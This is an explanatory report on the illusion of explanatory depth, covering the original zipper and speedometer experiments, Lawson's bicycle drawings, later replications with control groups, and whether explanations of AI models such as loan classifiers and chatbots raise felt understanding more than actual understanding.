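# The Illusion of Explanatory Depth and How AI Explanations Enlarge It

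## What the illusion is and what it means to understand an AI model

The illusion of explanatory depth is people's tendency to overrate how well they understand the way something works. In the stock example, someone who has used zippers since childhood will usually say they know how one works. When asked what the slider does to the teeth, and why the teeth stay shut after the slider has moved on, many people find that they can picture a zipper closing but can't explain much more, and they become less confident in their understanding. The slider brings the two rows together at an angle, so that each tooth can slip between two teeth on the other side. Once the rows lie straight again, the teeth hold each other in place.

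The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion in 2002, after experiments in which people rated their understanding of everyday devices, wrote out how the devices work (verbalisation), and then gave themselves lower ratings. The illusion is narrower than general overconfidence. People overrate their grasp of a causal mechanism, meaning which part acts on which and what happens next. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, note that the illusion covers toilets, zippers and natural processes such as snow formation, but doesn't seem to affect people's knowledge of the world's capital cities.

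Everyday English makes the mistake easier because "How does this work?" can ask either how to use a thing or what its mechanism is. In an example from *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker may ask the question to find out which button to press, not to learn about short-range radio waves. A person who can operate a thing may sincerely say they know how it works in both senses. Similarly, many people get good work out of a chatbot, and when they say they know how it works, they may mean only that they know how to use it.

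### Models and their explanations

In this report, an AI model is a program that turns an input into an output using a rule derived from training on data, rather than one a programmer wrote. Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a $10,000 loan. The bank's model takes in her income, existing debts, late payments over the past two years and a couple of dozen other entries, and returns either "approve" or "reject". Researchers call these entries features, and they call a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels a classifier.

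Some classifiers, called white boxes, are simple enough for a person to read. For example, the bank could add points for each thousand dollars of income, subtract points for each late payment, and approve anyone whose total is above a fixed number. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) defines a black box as a model that either gives outsiders no access to its inner numbers or is too complex to explain in terms a person could follow. Neural networks, which have a very large number of adjustable values, are the familiar example.

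Chatbots run on language models, which take in text and generate text piece by piece. If a loan officer pasted the woman's application into a chatbot and asked whether to lend, the reply would probably contain a verdict and a paragraph of reasons. The same model generates both. The reasons may describe what produced the verdict, or they may only read like what a sensible loan officer would write. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output, and a reader cannot judge it from how plausible the explanation sounds.

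Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that builds explanations for models like these. If the bank's classifier rejects the woman and she wants to know why, the answer is a local explanation, an account of why the model gave this one output. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) also use a rejected loan application as their example of the local case in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. Two kinds of local explanation are common in the research.

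A feature attribution divides the credit for the output among the features. The model might give the average applicant a 70 per cent chance of repaying and this woman 38 per cent. An attribution could then split the 32-point difference by subtracting 25 points for her debts and 12 for her late payments, and adding 5 for her income. The bank would probably show her the attribution as a bar chart.

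A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "If your debts had been $4,000 instead of $9,000, the model would have approved the loan." It contains no weights or shares, and its appeal is that the woman can act on it.

She can't learn from either of these how the model treats other people. Her debts lowered her score by 25 points, but the same debts might barely lower the score of a surgeon on four times her income, and she can't find that out from the attribution. Global understanding means knowing how a model behaves across its whole range of inputs. For the points system, a copy of the points table would be a global explanation and would more or less supply that understanding. For a black box, people often have to piece it together from local explanations, and they can easily get it wrong. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the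 Beholder* (2021) warns that a counterfactual often holds for a single case, but people tend to extend it to unseen and possibly unrelated ones. It links the overconfidence that may follow to the illusion of explanatory depth. The woman, for example, tells her brother to get his debts under $4,000 before he applies, without knowing whether he needs to.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on the field's open problems, suggests that knowing why a model made a single prediction may not be the same type of understanding as a person gets from an account of the whole model. If so, a person could have a hundred correct local explanations and still not understand the model.

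### Felt understanding and actual understanding

Felt understanding is how well a person says they understand something. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, asking participants to rate how much they agree with a statement such as "I understand this decision algorithm". Actual understanding is how well the person does on a test. Rong and colleagues call these subjective and objective understanding and observe that the two often differ. Philosophers have made a similar distinction. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) treats understanding and the sense of understanding as separate things that often don't match, possibly in scientists as well as in everyone else.

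A test of understanding is harder to write than a questionnaire, because somebody has to decide what a person who understands a model can do. The most common answer is that they can predict what it will do. In forward simulation, one of the experiments Doshi-Velez and Kim propose, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. For example, the participant reads a new loan application and answers "approve" or "reject". The correct response is the one the model would give, even if the model is wrong. If it would reject an applicant who would have repaid the loan, the correct response is "reject".

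Testing whether people can predict a model's output is attractive because each trial has a right answer, researchers can score it without judging anyone's writing, and the task requires something a user of the model would need to do. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, defend the test as a minimal requirement. If an explanation can't help people predict a model's output in a controlled setting where they have no background knowledge to rely on, it probably won't improve their decisions in practice.

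In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version of the test, the participant sees the explanation together with the input, but *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) points out that many explanations reveal the output. A participant can predict a rejection from a chart headed "why we said no" without understanding the model. To avoid this, researchers can show people the explanation for one application, change a few entries in the application, and ask what the model would do now. Rong and colleagues also pass on a warning that prediction is a fair measure only when the model is simple enough for a person to hold in mind. For bigger models, researchers ask narrower questions instead, such as which features the model uses at all, or whether a higher income would raise this applicant's score.

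Even a well-built prediction test does not fully measure understanding. Participants may score well for reasons unrelated to the explanation, since most people can guess that large debts and late payments lead a bank to reject an applicant. A correct prediction can also rest on a wrong account of the mechanism. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, give the example of Isaac Newton, who in the 1690s correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. He then gave a flawed verbal explanation that would have led to wrong answers on slight variants of the problem. Similarly, some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted a simulated AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when they had to say what it used.

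*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines understanding as having one or more abilities, ranging from recognising a thing to designing it. On this view, prediction is only one of several abilities, so a good score in forward simulation is evidence of understanding and a bad score is evidence that at least one important piece is missing, but neither is conclusive. Since the word "understanding" in a study's title can refer to quite different achievements, it is useful to check which one the researchers tested.

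### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of AI and the illusion of explanatory depth often run three claims together.

1. People overrate their understanding of an AI model.
2. Explanations raise felt understanding of the model.
3. Explanations do not raise actual understanding to match.

The first claim could be true even if no explanations existed. Suppose some loan officers have never seen an attribution. They rate their understanding of the bank's model at 6 out of 7, then predict its decisions no better than chance. They have the illusion, but no explanation caused it. Their calibration is poor, meaning that their confidence does not match how often they are right.

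The second claim on its own isn't worrying either, because felt understanding should rise when people learn something. If the bank gives the officers attributions, and their ratings rise from 4 to 6 while their correct predictions rise from five in ten to nine in ten, then the explanations have worked.

Inflation is a rise in felt understanding without a comparable rise in actual understanding, as when ratings go from 4 to 6 but correct predictions stay at five in ten. It requires both the second and third claims to be true, and a researcher can establish it only by comparing both measures with and without the explanations, or before and after them. A study that gives everyone an explanation and finds them overconfident shows only the first claim. The words "to match" are also hard to apply exactly, because a point on a seven-point scale and a correct prediction have no common unit, so cases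 between the clear extremes take some care to judge.

Few user studies of explanations measure both subjective and objective understanding. Of the 97 papers that Rong and colleagues surveyed, they list 22 under subjective understanding and 25 under objective understanding, with only nine under both. They conclude that explanations improve subjective understanding and have mixed effects on objective understanding. This supports the second claim fairly well. It supports the third less strongly than it appears to, because "mixed" means that in some studies people did learn to predict the model better, and because much of the evidence on the two kinds of understanding comes from different papers with different participants, models and tasks.

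The distinction matters because people use explanations to check AI systems. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that nobody can list in advance every way a complex system might fail or discriminate, and that an explanation lets a person check whether the system's reasoning is sound. A loan officer who feels she understands a system better when she doesn't has less reason to look further than one who knows she doesn't understand it, so she is in a worse position to check its reasoning.

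### Understanding the model and understanding the world

People also use AI to learn about things other than the model itself. After her rejection, the woman might ask a chatbot how interest compounds, or why lenders care so much about late payments, and come away feeling that she understands credit. Testing that understanding properly would mean asking her questions about credit, rather than asking her to predict the chatbot's next answer.

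*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) separates these two kinds of understanding and deliberately covers both. Besides the narrow task of explaining an AI system's inner workings, it includes cases where an AI explains a grammar rule to a language learner or a board game to a new player. This is a reasonable way to define a field, but it means that a finding about "explanations and understanding" can concern either kind, and results for one do not transfer to the other without further evidence. The woman can learn compound interest well from a chatbot whose workings she does not understand at all, and an analyst at the bank may predict the classifier's every decision while having a mistaken theory of why borrowers default.

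*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a paper on people who take their personal troubles to chatbots, shows how easily an argument can move from people's understanding of a model to their understanding of the subject it explains. The paper cites the 2002 work on zippers and bicycles, along with evidence that users of explainable AI overrate their grasp of a model. It concludes that a chatbot's tidy account of someone's life will give that person a false sense of having understood it. That may well be right, but the evidence on explainable AI doesn't test how well people understand their own lives, which would need a separate study.

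An explanation of a model can be mistaken for an explanation of the world. "Late payments lowered your score" explains the bank's model, but it sounds like a claim that people who pay late go on to default because they pay late. The model may only have picked up a correlation. People take a model that predicts well as a sign that they know the cause, which Shiffrin and colleagues count among the common illusions of understanding. They also list the belief, held by someone who receives an explanation, that whoever gave it understands the subject well and has explained it correctly and completely. When a chatbot gives the explanation, that second belief can be wrong about both credit and the chatbot itself.

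## The original experiments with zippers and speedometers

*The misunderstood limits of folk science* (Rozenblit and Keil, 2002) reports twelve studies, which found that people know less about how ordinary things work than they think they do. Psychologists have long suggested that people carry informal theories of the world. Adults and even young children seem to have a rough physics, biology and psychology, and in the strongest version of the idea, these theories fit together much as scientific ones do. Someone with such a theory should be able to explain, at least in outline, how a familiar device works. In *Folkscience*, Keil (2003) treats the finding as a fact that anyone who believes in such theories has to account for.

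### Five ratings of a speedometer

Participants first learned to rate their understanding on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers showed them examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding so that everyone would mean roughly the same thing by a given number. For a ballpoint pen, shallow understanding might be knowing that ink comes out of the tip when you write. Partial understanding would include knowing that there is a ball in the tip. Deep understanding would include knowing how the ball turns against the paper, picks up ink on its inner side and carries it round to the page. Without this training, a person could reasonably rate their understanding of a pen as 7 because they can write with one.

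Participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, including zippers and can openers. With so many to rate, few people are likely to think through each mechanism before choosing a number. According to Gaviria and Corredor (2024) in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants next wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the 48, in which each step had to cause the next. For each of the four, they then answered a question that required understanding the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding again along the way, for a total of five ratings for each thing they explained.

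Suppose one of the four is an older speedometer with a needle, and the participant has been driving for twenty years. (Her ratings here are invented.) She first rates her understanding a 5. When she has to write out the steps, she can say only that the wheels turn something, and that the faster it turns, the further the needle goes. She can't say what the wheels turn, or why the needle settles at 40 instead of swinging all the way round, so she lowers her rating to 3. The question might then ask what the dial would show if the owner fitted bigger wheels. She notices that she is guessing and lowers her rating to 2.

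Then she reads the expert's account. A cable from the gearbox spins a magnet inside a metal cup. The magnet doesn't touch the cup, but its movement creates electric currents in the metal that drag the cup round in the same direction. A small spring pulls the cup the other way. The needle is attached to the cup, so it stops where the drag and the spring balance. A faster spin moves that point further round the dial. Bigger wheels would carry the car further on each turn, so the cable would turn fewer times per mile and the dial would read too low.

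She gives the last two ratings after reading the account. She rates her understanding of the speedometer before the reading at 2 and her current understanding at 6. Having both ratings helps the researchers check whether the exercise had only discouraged her about her knowledge in general, since she would then have less reason to raise her rating at the end.

Gaviria and Corredor report that ratings in the original experiments fell by an estimated Cohen's *d* of 0.49 after people tried to explain, a figure other researchers calculated from Studies 2 and 3. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a rating from the average. If the standard deviation were 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, the average rating would have fallen by about three quarters of a point. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average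 rating before explaining was higher than about 69 per cent of the ratings afterwards.

Psychologists would call that a medium-sized effect. It is consistent with people revising their opinion of themselves somewhat, rather than suddenly deciding that they know nothing. A small study could miss it, because a researcher comparing two separate groups would need about 64 people in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

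The written explanations suggest that the lower ratings were more accurate. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) reports that people may give only one or two correct components when asked about things as simple as cylinder locks, flush toilets and bicycles. They often don't realize they have these gaps until they try to explain. This is the usual interpretation of the falling ratings, though Meyers and colleagues have since challenged it.

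### Why capital cities and film plots matter

The first six studies don't rule out the possibility that the effect is ordinary overconfidence, which would not need a new name. People overrate themselves in many ways, and perhaps they lower their ratings a little whenever they have to produce the knowledge they just rated, whatever kind of knowledge it is.

In Studies 7 to 10, Rozenblit and Keil tested other kinds of knowledge. They asked about facts such as the names of capital cities, the plots of films, and procedures such as cooking pasta and, as Shiffrin and colleagues mention, making an international phone call. They also asked about natural phenomena such as tides and rainbows, which have causal mechanisms just as devices do. Participants showed the illusion for natural phenomena. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, report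 that the illusion was absent for procedures and greatly diminished for facts and narratives.

General overconfidence can't easily explain this pattern. A person who overestimates her knowledge of everything should overestimate her knowledge of capital cities too, and her ratings should drop when she has to name them. Her ratings for capitals should also drop if she lowers them because she is tired or thinks the researchers expect it. The drop for zippers has to come from something that zippers and tides share but pasta and films lack.

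Capital cities are the weakest part of the argument, because naming one is a very different task from explaining a lock. If someone asks how well you know the capital of Peru, either "Lima" comes to mind or it doesn't, so you have more or less taken the test by the time you rate your knowledge. Explaining a lock also takes much longer and leaves more room for error. Film plots are a closer comparison. A plot can have dozens of events, many of which cause later ones, and retelling it takes several minutes, yet people judged fairly well how much of it they could retell. Procedures also have several steps. So the illusion doesn't seem to come simply from having to give a long, complicated answer.

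### Where the early confidence comes from

In Studies 11 and 12, Rozenblit and Keil investigated what makes people initially confident that they understand a device, and what makes them more confident than their explanations turn out to justify. These questions differ because a high rating isn't always a mistake. Most people would probably rate their understanding of scissors highly, and most could explain scissors well enough.

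People overrate their understanding a good deal more for mechanical things whose parts they can see, such as bicycles, zippers and can openers, than for things like computers, whose parts are mostly hidden. A person looking at a computer's closed case has little reason to feel that she knows what happens inside. The difference is still slightly surprising, because a visible mechanism ought to be easier to learn.

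Rozenblit and Keil attribute the illusion to people mistaking what they can see for what they have stored in memory. Someone holding a can opener can probably explain how it works by turning the handle and watching the toothed wheel pull the rim of the can past the blade. This takes so little effort that she feels she already knew it. Her confidence is justified while she can look at the can opener, but once it is back in the drawer, she has to rely on memory and finds that she never stored where the blade sits or what the teeth grip.

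They also proposed that people mistake knowing a higher-level description of a device for understanding its mechanism. Most people know that pressing the handle of a toilet empties the tank into the bowl, that the bowl then drains, and that the tank refills. That is enough to use a toilet, but it doesn't explain why the bowl drains. In many toilets, the rush of water fills a bent pipe behind the bowl and starts a siphon, which pulls the contents over the bend until air gets in. A person who knows what each stage does can easily feel that she knows how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that this may be attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question instead of a harder one without noticing.

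People can make the same mistake about the natural world. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes people who assume that if they understand a phenomenon as they observe it, they also understand the underlying mechanism. For instance, someone may know that a rainbow appears when the sun is behind her and rain is in front of her, without knowing what a raindrop does to light. Gaviria and Corredor's example is climate change, where a person can list the disasters associated with it without knowing how greenhouse gases interact with infrared light.

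Another proposed cause is that causal explanations have no clear end point. Someone explaining a zipper could stop after saying that the slider pushes the teeth together, or she could go on to explain why the teeth lock, why they don't slip sideways, and why the metal is stiff enough to hold. Because each answer leaves room for another question, she can't easily tell when she has left out something important. A blog post, *Illusion of Explanatory Depth* (2006), contrasts this with stories, which have definite beginnings and endings. Someone who has forgotten how a film ends usually knows that she has forgotten.

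The remaining cause is that people rarely have to explain how things work. They retell films to friends, and they discover mistaken ideas about cooking pasta when they cook it, but few people past childhood are asked to explain a zipper. They therefore have few memories of trying and failing that would lead them to rate their understanding lower. Because they rarely give explanations, they also seldom compare their scattered beliefs. Keil gives the example of a child who is sure that all birds fly, that a penguin is a bird, and that penguins can't fly. Adults can be just as careless, and students who think they have thoroughly understood a passage often miss outright contradictions in it.

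People usually have little need to explain how things work, because somebody else can. If the toilet breaks, most people phone a plumber. Keil argues that scientists depend on one another in the same way. Most researchers who scan brains with functional magnetic resonance imaging have only a modest grasp of how the signals become pictures, and they could hardly get any work done without trusting the physicists and programmers who do understand it. He thinks lay people can also get by with a crude idea of a mechanism, because they often have a fairly good idea of who would know more.

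Of these four causes, only the visibility of parts has fairly direct support, since the illusion varies with how much of a device people can see. The other three fit the results for capitals and films, but those results don't distinguish among them. A film plot has a definite ending, and people also retell films often, so either difference could explain why people judge their knowledge of films more accurately. The four causes could easily work together, and later researchers have proposed others, some of them social.

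### Children

Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, studied the illusion in children in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade (roughly ages five to ten). They ran two studies with 48 children from each grade. Some children judged how well they understood devices and others judged how well they knew procedures, the contrast that had mattered most with adults.

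The illusion was clear in second and fourth graders. Seven-year-olds have had little or no teaching in mechanics, so the illusion does not depend on having half-forgotten a physics course. Mills and Keil also asked adults to rate the children's explanations, which gave them a measure of quality independent of the children's own ratings.

### Bicycles, where the answer can be checked

Rozenblit and Keil mostly measured how well people said they understood things. In 2006 Rebecca Lawson, a psychologist at the University of Liverpool, published a test of what people actually know about bicycles. She chose the bicycle because its visible parts should make the illusion strong, and because almost everybody has used one. Even among participants who seldom or never cycled, 97 per cent had learned to ride and 45 per cent owned a bicycle.

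Each participant received an unfinished sketch of a bicycle. They rated their knowledge of how bicycles work from 1 to 7, then drew in the missing part of the frame, the pedals and the chain. Because some people draw badly, participants also picked the correct frame, pedals and chain from sets of four pictures. At the end they rated their knowledge again.

Lawson counted only mistakes that would seriously impair the bicycle. Some people joined the front and back wheels with a solid piece of frame, which would make steering impossible. Some put the pedals where they could not drive the chain. The most common mistake in the drawings involved the chain, which should run from the pedals to the back wheel. Many participants looped it around both wheels, so it would have to stretch whenever the rider turned the handlebars.

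| Group | People | At least one error in the drawing | At least one error with the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44% | 40% |
| Non-experts told to think about function | 94 | 60% | 55% |
| Cycling experts | 68 | 9% | 13% |
| Non-experts with a real bicycle to look at | 58 | 16% | 12% |

People did almost as badly with the pictures as with the drawings, so poor drawing can't explain much of the result. They hadn't misunderstood the task either. Lawson told the second group that their drawing ability didn't matter and asked them to think about what the pedals and chain do and how a rider steers, but they made more errors than the first group. She attributes most of that increase to the larger share of women in the second group, because non-expert women made about three times as many errors as men. She had not expected this difference and could not fully explain it. Greater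 experience with bicycles didn't seem to be the whole reason, since the non-expert men did about as well as the expert women, who cycled far more.

The group with a real bicycle in front of them best supports the idea that people confuse seeing with remembering. They came from the same population as the first group but did about as well as the cycling experts. They could copy everything they needed from the bicycle. Other people had apparently never memorized much of this information, despite years of looking at bicycles.

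A correct drawing doesn't prove that a person understands a bicycle, because they could remember from photographs where the chain goes without knowing what it does. A wrong drawing is stronger evidence that they don't understand it, because a person who knows that the pedals pull the chain and the chain turns the back wheel can work out where the chain has to go, even with a poor visual memory. Lawson also tested only one object, and said that other researchers should see whether the result holds for more.

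The self-ratings hardly changed. The average went from 4.6 before the drawing to 4.5 after it in the first group, and from 4.2 to 4.0 in the second, and neither fall was statistically significant. The experts' average rose slightly, from 5.4 to 5.6. A large share of the non-experts had just drawn a bicycle that wouldn't work properly, yet on average the non-experts rated their knowledge about as highly as before. The procedure included no expert account to compare with the drawing, and a chain around both wheels looks plausible on paper. A person who fills a gap with a confident mistake may not notice the gap, and the small fall in ratings was a poor guide to how much people had got wrong. People who rated themselves higher did tend to make fewer errors, but the correlations were modest, between about 0.3 and 0.5 in size.

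## Replications and what the fall in ratings measures

Lawson's participants hardly lowered their ratings of their own understanding, even after drawing bicycles that couldn't steer. In most other studies, ratings fell after people tried to explain something, including things that have little in common with a bicycle.

In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues asked people to explain in detail how government policies work. Afterwards, people rated their understanding of the policies lower, and their attitudes became more moderate. Neither change occurred when the researchers instead asked people to list reasons for their preferences. People can give reasons for supporting a policy without knowing how it works. For example, a voter can favour a flat tax because it is simple and seems fair, without being able to say what it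 would do to anyone's pay.

Zeveney and Marsh (2016), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in a Misunderstood Field*, asked 49 people how the symptoms of mental disorders such as depression develop, and 50 others how devices such as zippers work. People's ratings of their own understanding fell in both groups, but more for devices. The devices group began with higher ratings, but after people had explained everything, the two groups' ratings no longer differed significantly. So people overrated their understanding of mental disorders less, apparently because they claimed less to begin with.

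In a second experiment, 100 people rated their understanding of eight disorders, including schizophrenia and anorexia. Half of them then explained each disorder, and their average rating fell from 2.98 to 2.31 on the seven-point scale. The other half listed as many characteristics of each disorder as they could, and their average went from 2.97 to 3.02. Both halves rated everything twice, so rating twice can't by itself account for the fall among the people who explained. But most people can list a few symptoms of anorexia, and doing so may have made them feel more knowledgeable, which could have hidden a small fall caused by rating twice. A better comparison task would give people no information about how much they know.

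### Explaining one device and rating six

In the standard procedure, people re-rate only the things they have explained. If someone fails to explain a zipper and lowers her rating for zippers, she seems to have discovered a gap in her knowledge of zippers. Perhaps she would also have lowered her rating for helicopters, which she had not explained and so did not re-rate.

In the first experiment by Meyers and colleagues, 240 people from the United States and Canada rated how well they understood six devices: a zipper, a speedometer, a piano key, a helicopter, a sewing machine and a quartz watch. Each person wrote an explanation of one device and then rated all six again. The average rating fell from 3.99 to 3.60 for the explained device and from 3.99 to 3.45 for the other five.

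Ratings for some devices fell more when people had explained that same device, and ratings for others fell more when people had explained a different one. The average rating for quartz watches didn't change at all among people who had explained a zipper. Because of this variation, Meyers and colleagues caution against concluding that explaining a zipper lowers people's confidence about speedometers more than their confidence about zippers.

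If explaining a device exposes gaps in understanding that also matter for similar devices, the fall in ratings should be larger for devices that resemble the explained one. Participants rated how similar each pair was on a five-point scale. The speedometer and the quartz watch averaged 4.05, and the zipper and the helicopter 3.31. The researchers found no sign that similarity predicted the fall. The test was weak because participants rated all the pairs as fairly similar and were asked about general resemblance rather than shared mechanisms.

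Roeder and Nelson had already found that the fall in ratings spreads to other topics, in an unpublished 2015 manuscript that Meyers and colleagues discovered only after finishing their own work. People who explained how a national flat tax might work then reported understanding merit-based pay for teachers less well. The manuscript's three experiments gave mixed results on whether ratings of a policy fell more after people explained that policy or a different one. Roeder's dissertation, *The Disparity Between What We Know and How We Communicate* (2016), also reports that explaining one thing lowers ratings for entirely different things. But Roeder and Nelson had no group that explained nothing, so they couldn't tell how much ratings would have fallen without any explaining. The first experiment by Meyers and colleagues had the same weakness.

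### How much ratings fall when nobody explains anything

People may give a lower rating the second time simply because they are being asked again. They may think harder about zippers, or take the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was too high. Researchers have also found that on many questionnaires, people tend to rate themselves higher the first time than they do later, even when nothing has happened in between.

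Meyers and colleagues therefore added a control group to their second experiment, which had 327 participants. Instead of explaining a device, people in this group retyped a dull description of a bedroom. The passage was about as long as a typical explanation, so both groups typed a similar amount. Copying it gave people no reason to think they understood helicopters any better or worse.

The third experiment had 264 participants and also included a copying group. Instead of the six devices, it used two devices, two natural phenomena (snow and earthquakes) and two political or economic topics (how legal immigration affects the American job market and how trade with China affects the average American).

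| What people rated | Average before | Average after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: the device they explained | 3.99 | 3.60 | 0.39 |
| Experiment 1: the other five devices | 3.99 | 3.45 | 0.54 |
| Experiment 2: the device they explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| Experiment 2: the other five devices | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| Experiment 2: all six, after copying text | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
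| Experiment 3: the topic they explained | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
| Experiment 3: the other five topics | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
| Experiment 3: all six, after copying text | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

In Experiment 2, ratings in the copying group fell about half as much as ratings for the explained device. If rating twice had the same effect on everyone, we can subtract the copying group's fall, and explaining a device lowered its rating by only 0.17 points. A researcher without a control group would report 0.36. In Experiment 3, the same subtraction leaves 0.06 points for the explained topic. That number is very uncertain because only 119 people gave explanations, and each explained only one topic. If the changes in their ratings varied as much as those in Experiment 1, the average fall for the explained topic could easily be off by 0.2 points in either direction.

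Rating twice doesn't account for the whole effect, though. Ratings for the unexplained items fell by 0.25 points more than in the copying group in Experiment 2, and by 0.27 points more in Experiment 3. Each person rated five unexplained items, so these averages are steadier than those for the explained item. In Experiment 3, the fall also spread to topics of a different kind from the explained one. Only one of the five unexplained topics was of the same kind, and its rating would have had to fall by more than two points to produce the average fall of 0.42 on its own.

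Rating twice has a small effect. In the two copying groups, Cohen's *d* was 0.13 and 0.08, or about 0.10 on average. Gaviria and Corredor estimated *d* at 0.49 for the original experiments, so if rating twice lowered ratings by a similar amount in 2002, most of the original fall would remain. It would account for a larger share of the fall in studies that find small falls. For the explained items in Experiments 2 and 3, *d* was only 0.19 and 0.11.

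The copying groups ended up larger than the explaining groups, with 172 people against 156 in Experiment 2 and 145 against 119 in Experiment 3. This suggests that some people quit when they saw they had to write an explanation. If those who stayed were unusually reflective, they might also have been unusually willing to lower their ratings, which would exaggerate the effect of explaining. Meyers and colleagues reply that the group sizes differed more in Experiment 3, yet its effects were smaller. This is somewhat reassuring, although the two experiments also covered different topics.

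### What people think the question means

Some of the fall in ratings may come from the ambiguity of "How does this work?" Someone may rate her understanding of a zipper as 6 because she can use one, then lower it to 3 when she learns that the researcher wants every causal step. She may never have overestimated how well she knew the mechanism.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this possibility with 83 students. They told some to rate how well they generally understood each device, as in the original experiments, and the others to rate how deeply they understood its physical and mechanical workings. The students then explained how a zipper and a manual air pump work. Across the two devices, ratings fell considerably less with the more specific instructions (*d* = 0.60 for the difference). They say that with these instructions the fall disappeared altogether for the pump. They conclude that much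 of the illusion arises because people first rate their knowledge of what a device does and later rate their knowledge of how its parts work.

The experiment was small, with students split among four conditions, and for the zipper the instructions had a statistically significant effect only when the researchers pooled conditions. Still, the result is a serious problem for the claim that the whole fall in ratings comes from people discovering their ignorance.

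A change in what people take the question to mean could also explain why the fall in ratings spreads from one object to another. Someone who has learned from the zipper that "understand" means "can give every step" would apply that standard to the helicopter too. Experiment 1 by Meyers and colleagues was especially open to this explanation because it left out the usual training on how to use the scale. In Experiment 2, they told people before both ratings that understanding meant being able to describe an unbroken chain of steps, each causing the next.

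The first ratings in Experiment 2 were about half a point lower than in Experiment 1, although the six devices were the same. The participants were different people, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it fits Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's finding that people claim less when they know the question is about mechanisms. The ratings then fell almost as much as in Experiment 1, by 0.36 points for the explained device and 0.44 for the others. So the clearer instructions seem to have reduced the initial overrating but not eliminated the fall that follows an explanation. Some participants may have skimmed the instructions and grasped the definition only when they had to write the explanation.

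### Gaps in one thing or doubts about everything

Someone who has written about snow then doubts her understanding of trade with China, even though writing about snow could not have exposed a gap in her knowledge of tariffs. It is therefore hard to see how people could be lowering their ratings only because they notice gaps in what they have explained.

The fall in ratings may spread to other topics because people's illusions are linked. On this view, a person separately overrates her knowledge of zippers, snow and trade. When she discovers that she was wrong about one, she suspects that she was wrong about the others in the same way. Alternatively, there may be no special illusion about mechanisms. She may have too high an opinion of her knowledge in general, and failing at a hard task lowers it for a while.

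Wilson and Marsh (2024), in *The Transferability of Explanation-Induced Knowledge Reassessment*, found that the fall in ratings spread even more strongly to devices people hadn't explained. They kept the original training on the rating scale. Each of 74 undergraduates rated twelve household devices, explained six of them one at a time, re-rating each straight after explaining it, and then re-rated the other six. Judging by the averages, ratings fell by about half a point for the explained devices and nine tenths of a point for the unexplained ones.

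The order of the tasks may account for some of that difference. Students re-rated the first explained device after one attempt at explaining, but re-rated the unexplained devices after six. If each poor explanation made them a little less confident, the unexplained devices would show the largest fall. Wilson and Marsh suggest that failing may have lowered the students' confidence about similar devices. Their experiment had no group that rated the devices without explaining any, so it can't show how much of either fall came from rating twice.

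Silk-Eglit and Kurtz found a result that also fits a loss of confidence. Before students wrote their explanations, the researchers asked some of them to think of things similar to each device, such as buttons, Velcro and staples for the zipper, and to say how each resembled the device and differed from it. They hoped this would help the students write deeper explanations and so rate themselves higher afterwards. Instead, their ratings fell further than those of students who had only described what the device looks like. One explanation the researchers offer is that the comparison task was harder, and that students let this affect how they rated themselves.

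The quality of an explanation does seem to matter for the device explained, even though these findings could suggest that any discouraging task would lower ratings. Wilson and Marsh had assistants count the causal links in each explanation, the places where one part acts on another. Ratings for an explained device fell more when the explanation had fewer links, and when the student judged it less complete. Neither measure significantly predicted how far ratings fell for the unexplained devices, although 74 students are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

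In the doctoral thesis *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, Meyers (2024) used ChatGPT to code the quality of explanations and found a similar difference. Ratings fell more when people's initial ratings were higher than the quality of their explanations warranted, but only for the items they had explained. Meyers concludes that when people fail to explain something, they notice gaps in their knowledge of it and temporarily feel less knowledgeable about most other things.

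This would help explain why ratings for the explained item don't fall more than the rest, even though people notice specific gaps. Someone who explains a zipper well has evidence that she understands zippers, so she may keep or even raise her rating, while someone who explains it badly lowers hers. The average includes both. Neither has new evidence about helicopters, so a general loss of confidence can lower that rating with nothing to offset it. None of the experiments tested this directly. A test could give some people a hard task that requires no explanation, such as difficult arithmetic, and measure how far their ratings fall.

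### Why pasta still matters

People show no illusion of explanatory depth for procedures such as cooking pasta, a result Meyers found again in 2024. This is still the main evidence against general overconfidence as the explanation for the illusion. It is also evidence that rating twice does not fully explain the fall in ratings, since people who describe a procedure also rate themselves twice.

Policies make the contrast harder to interpret. The illusion was supposed to be strongest for devices with visible working parts, and a flat tax has none. People's knowledge of a policy also mixes facts, stories about who proposed it, opinions about fairness and perhaps some idea of what it would cause. Rozenblit and Keil found much smaller illusions for facts and stories, so when someone's rating for a policy falls, it's hard to tell which kind of knowledge they have become less sure of.

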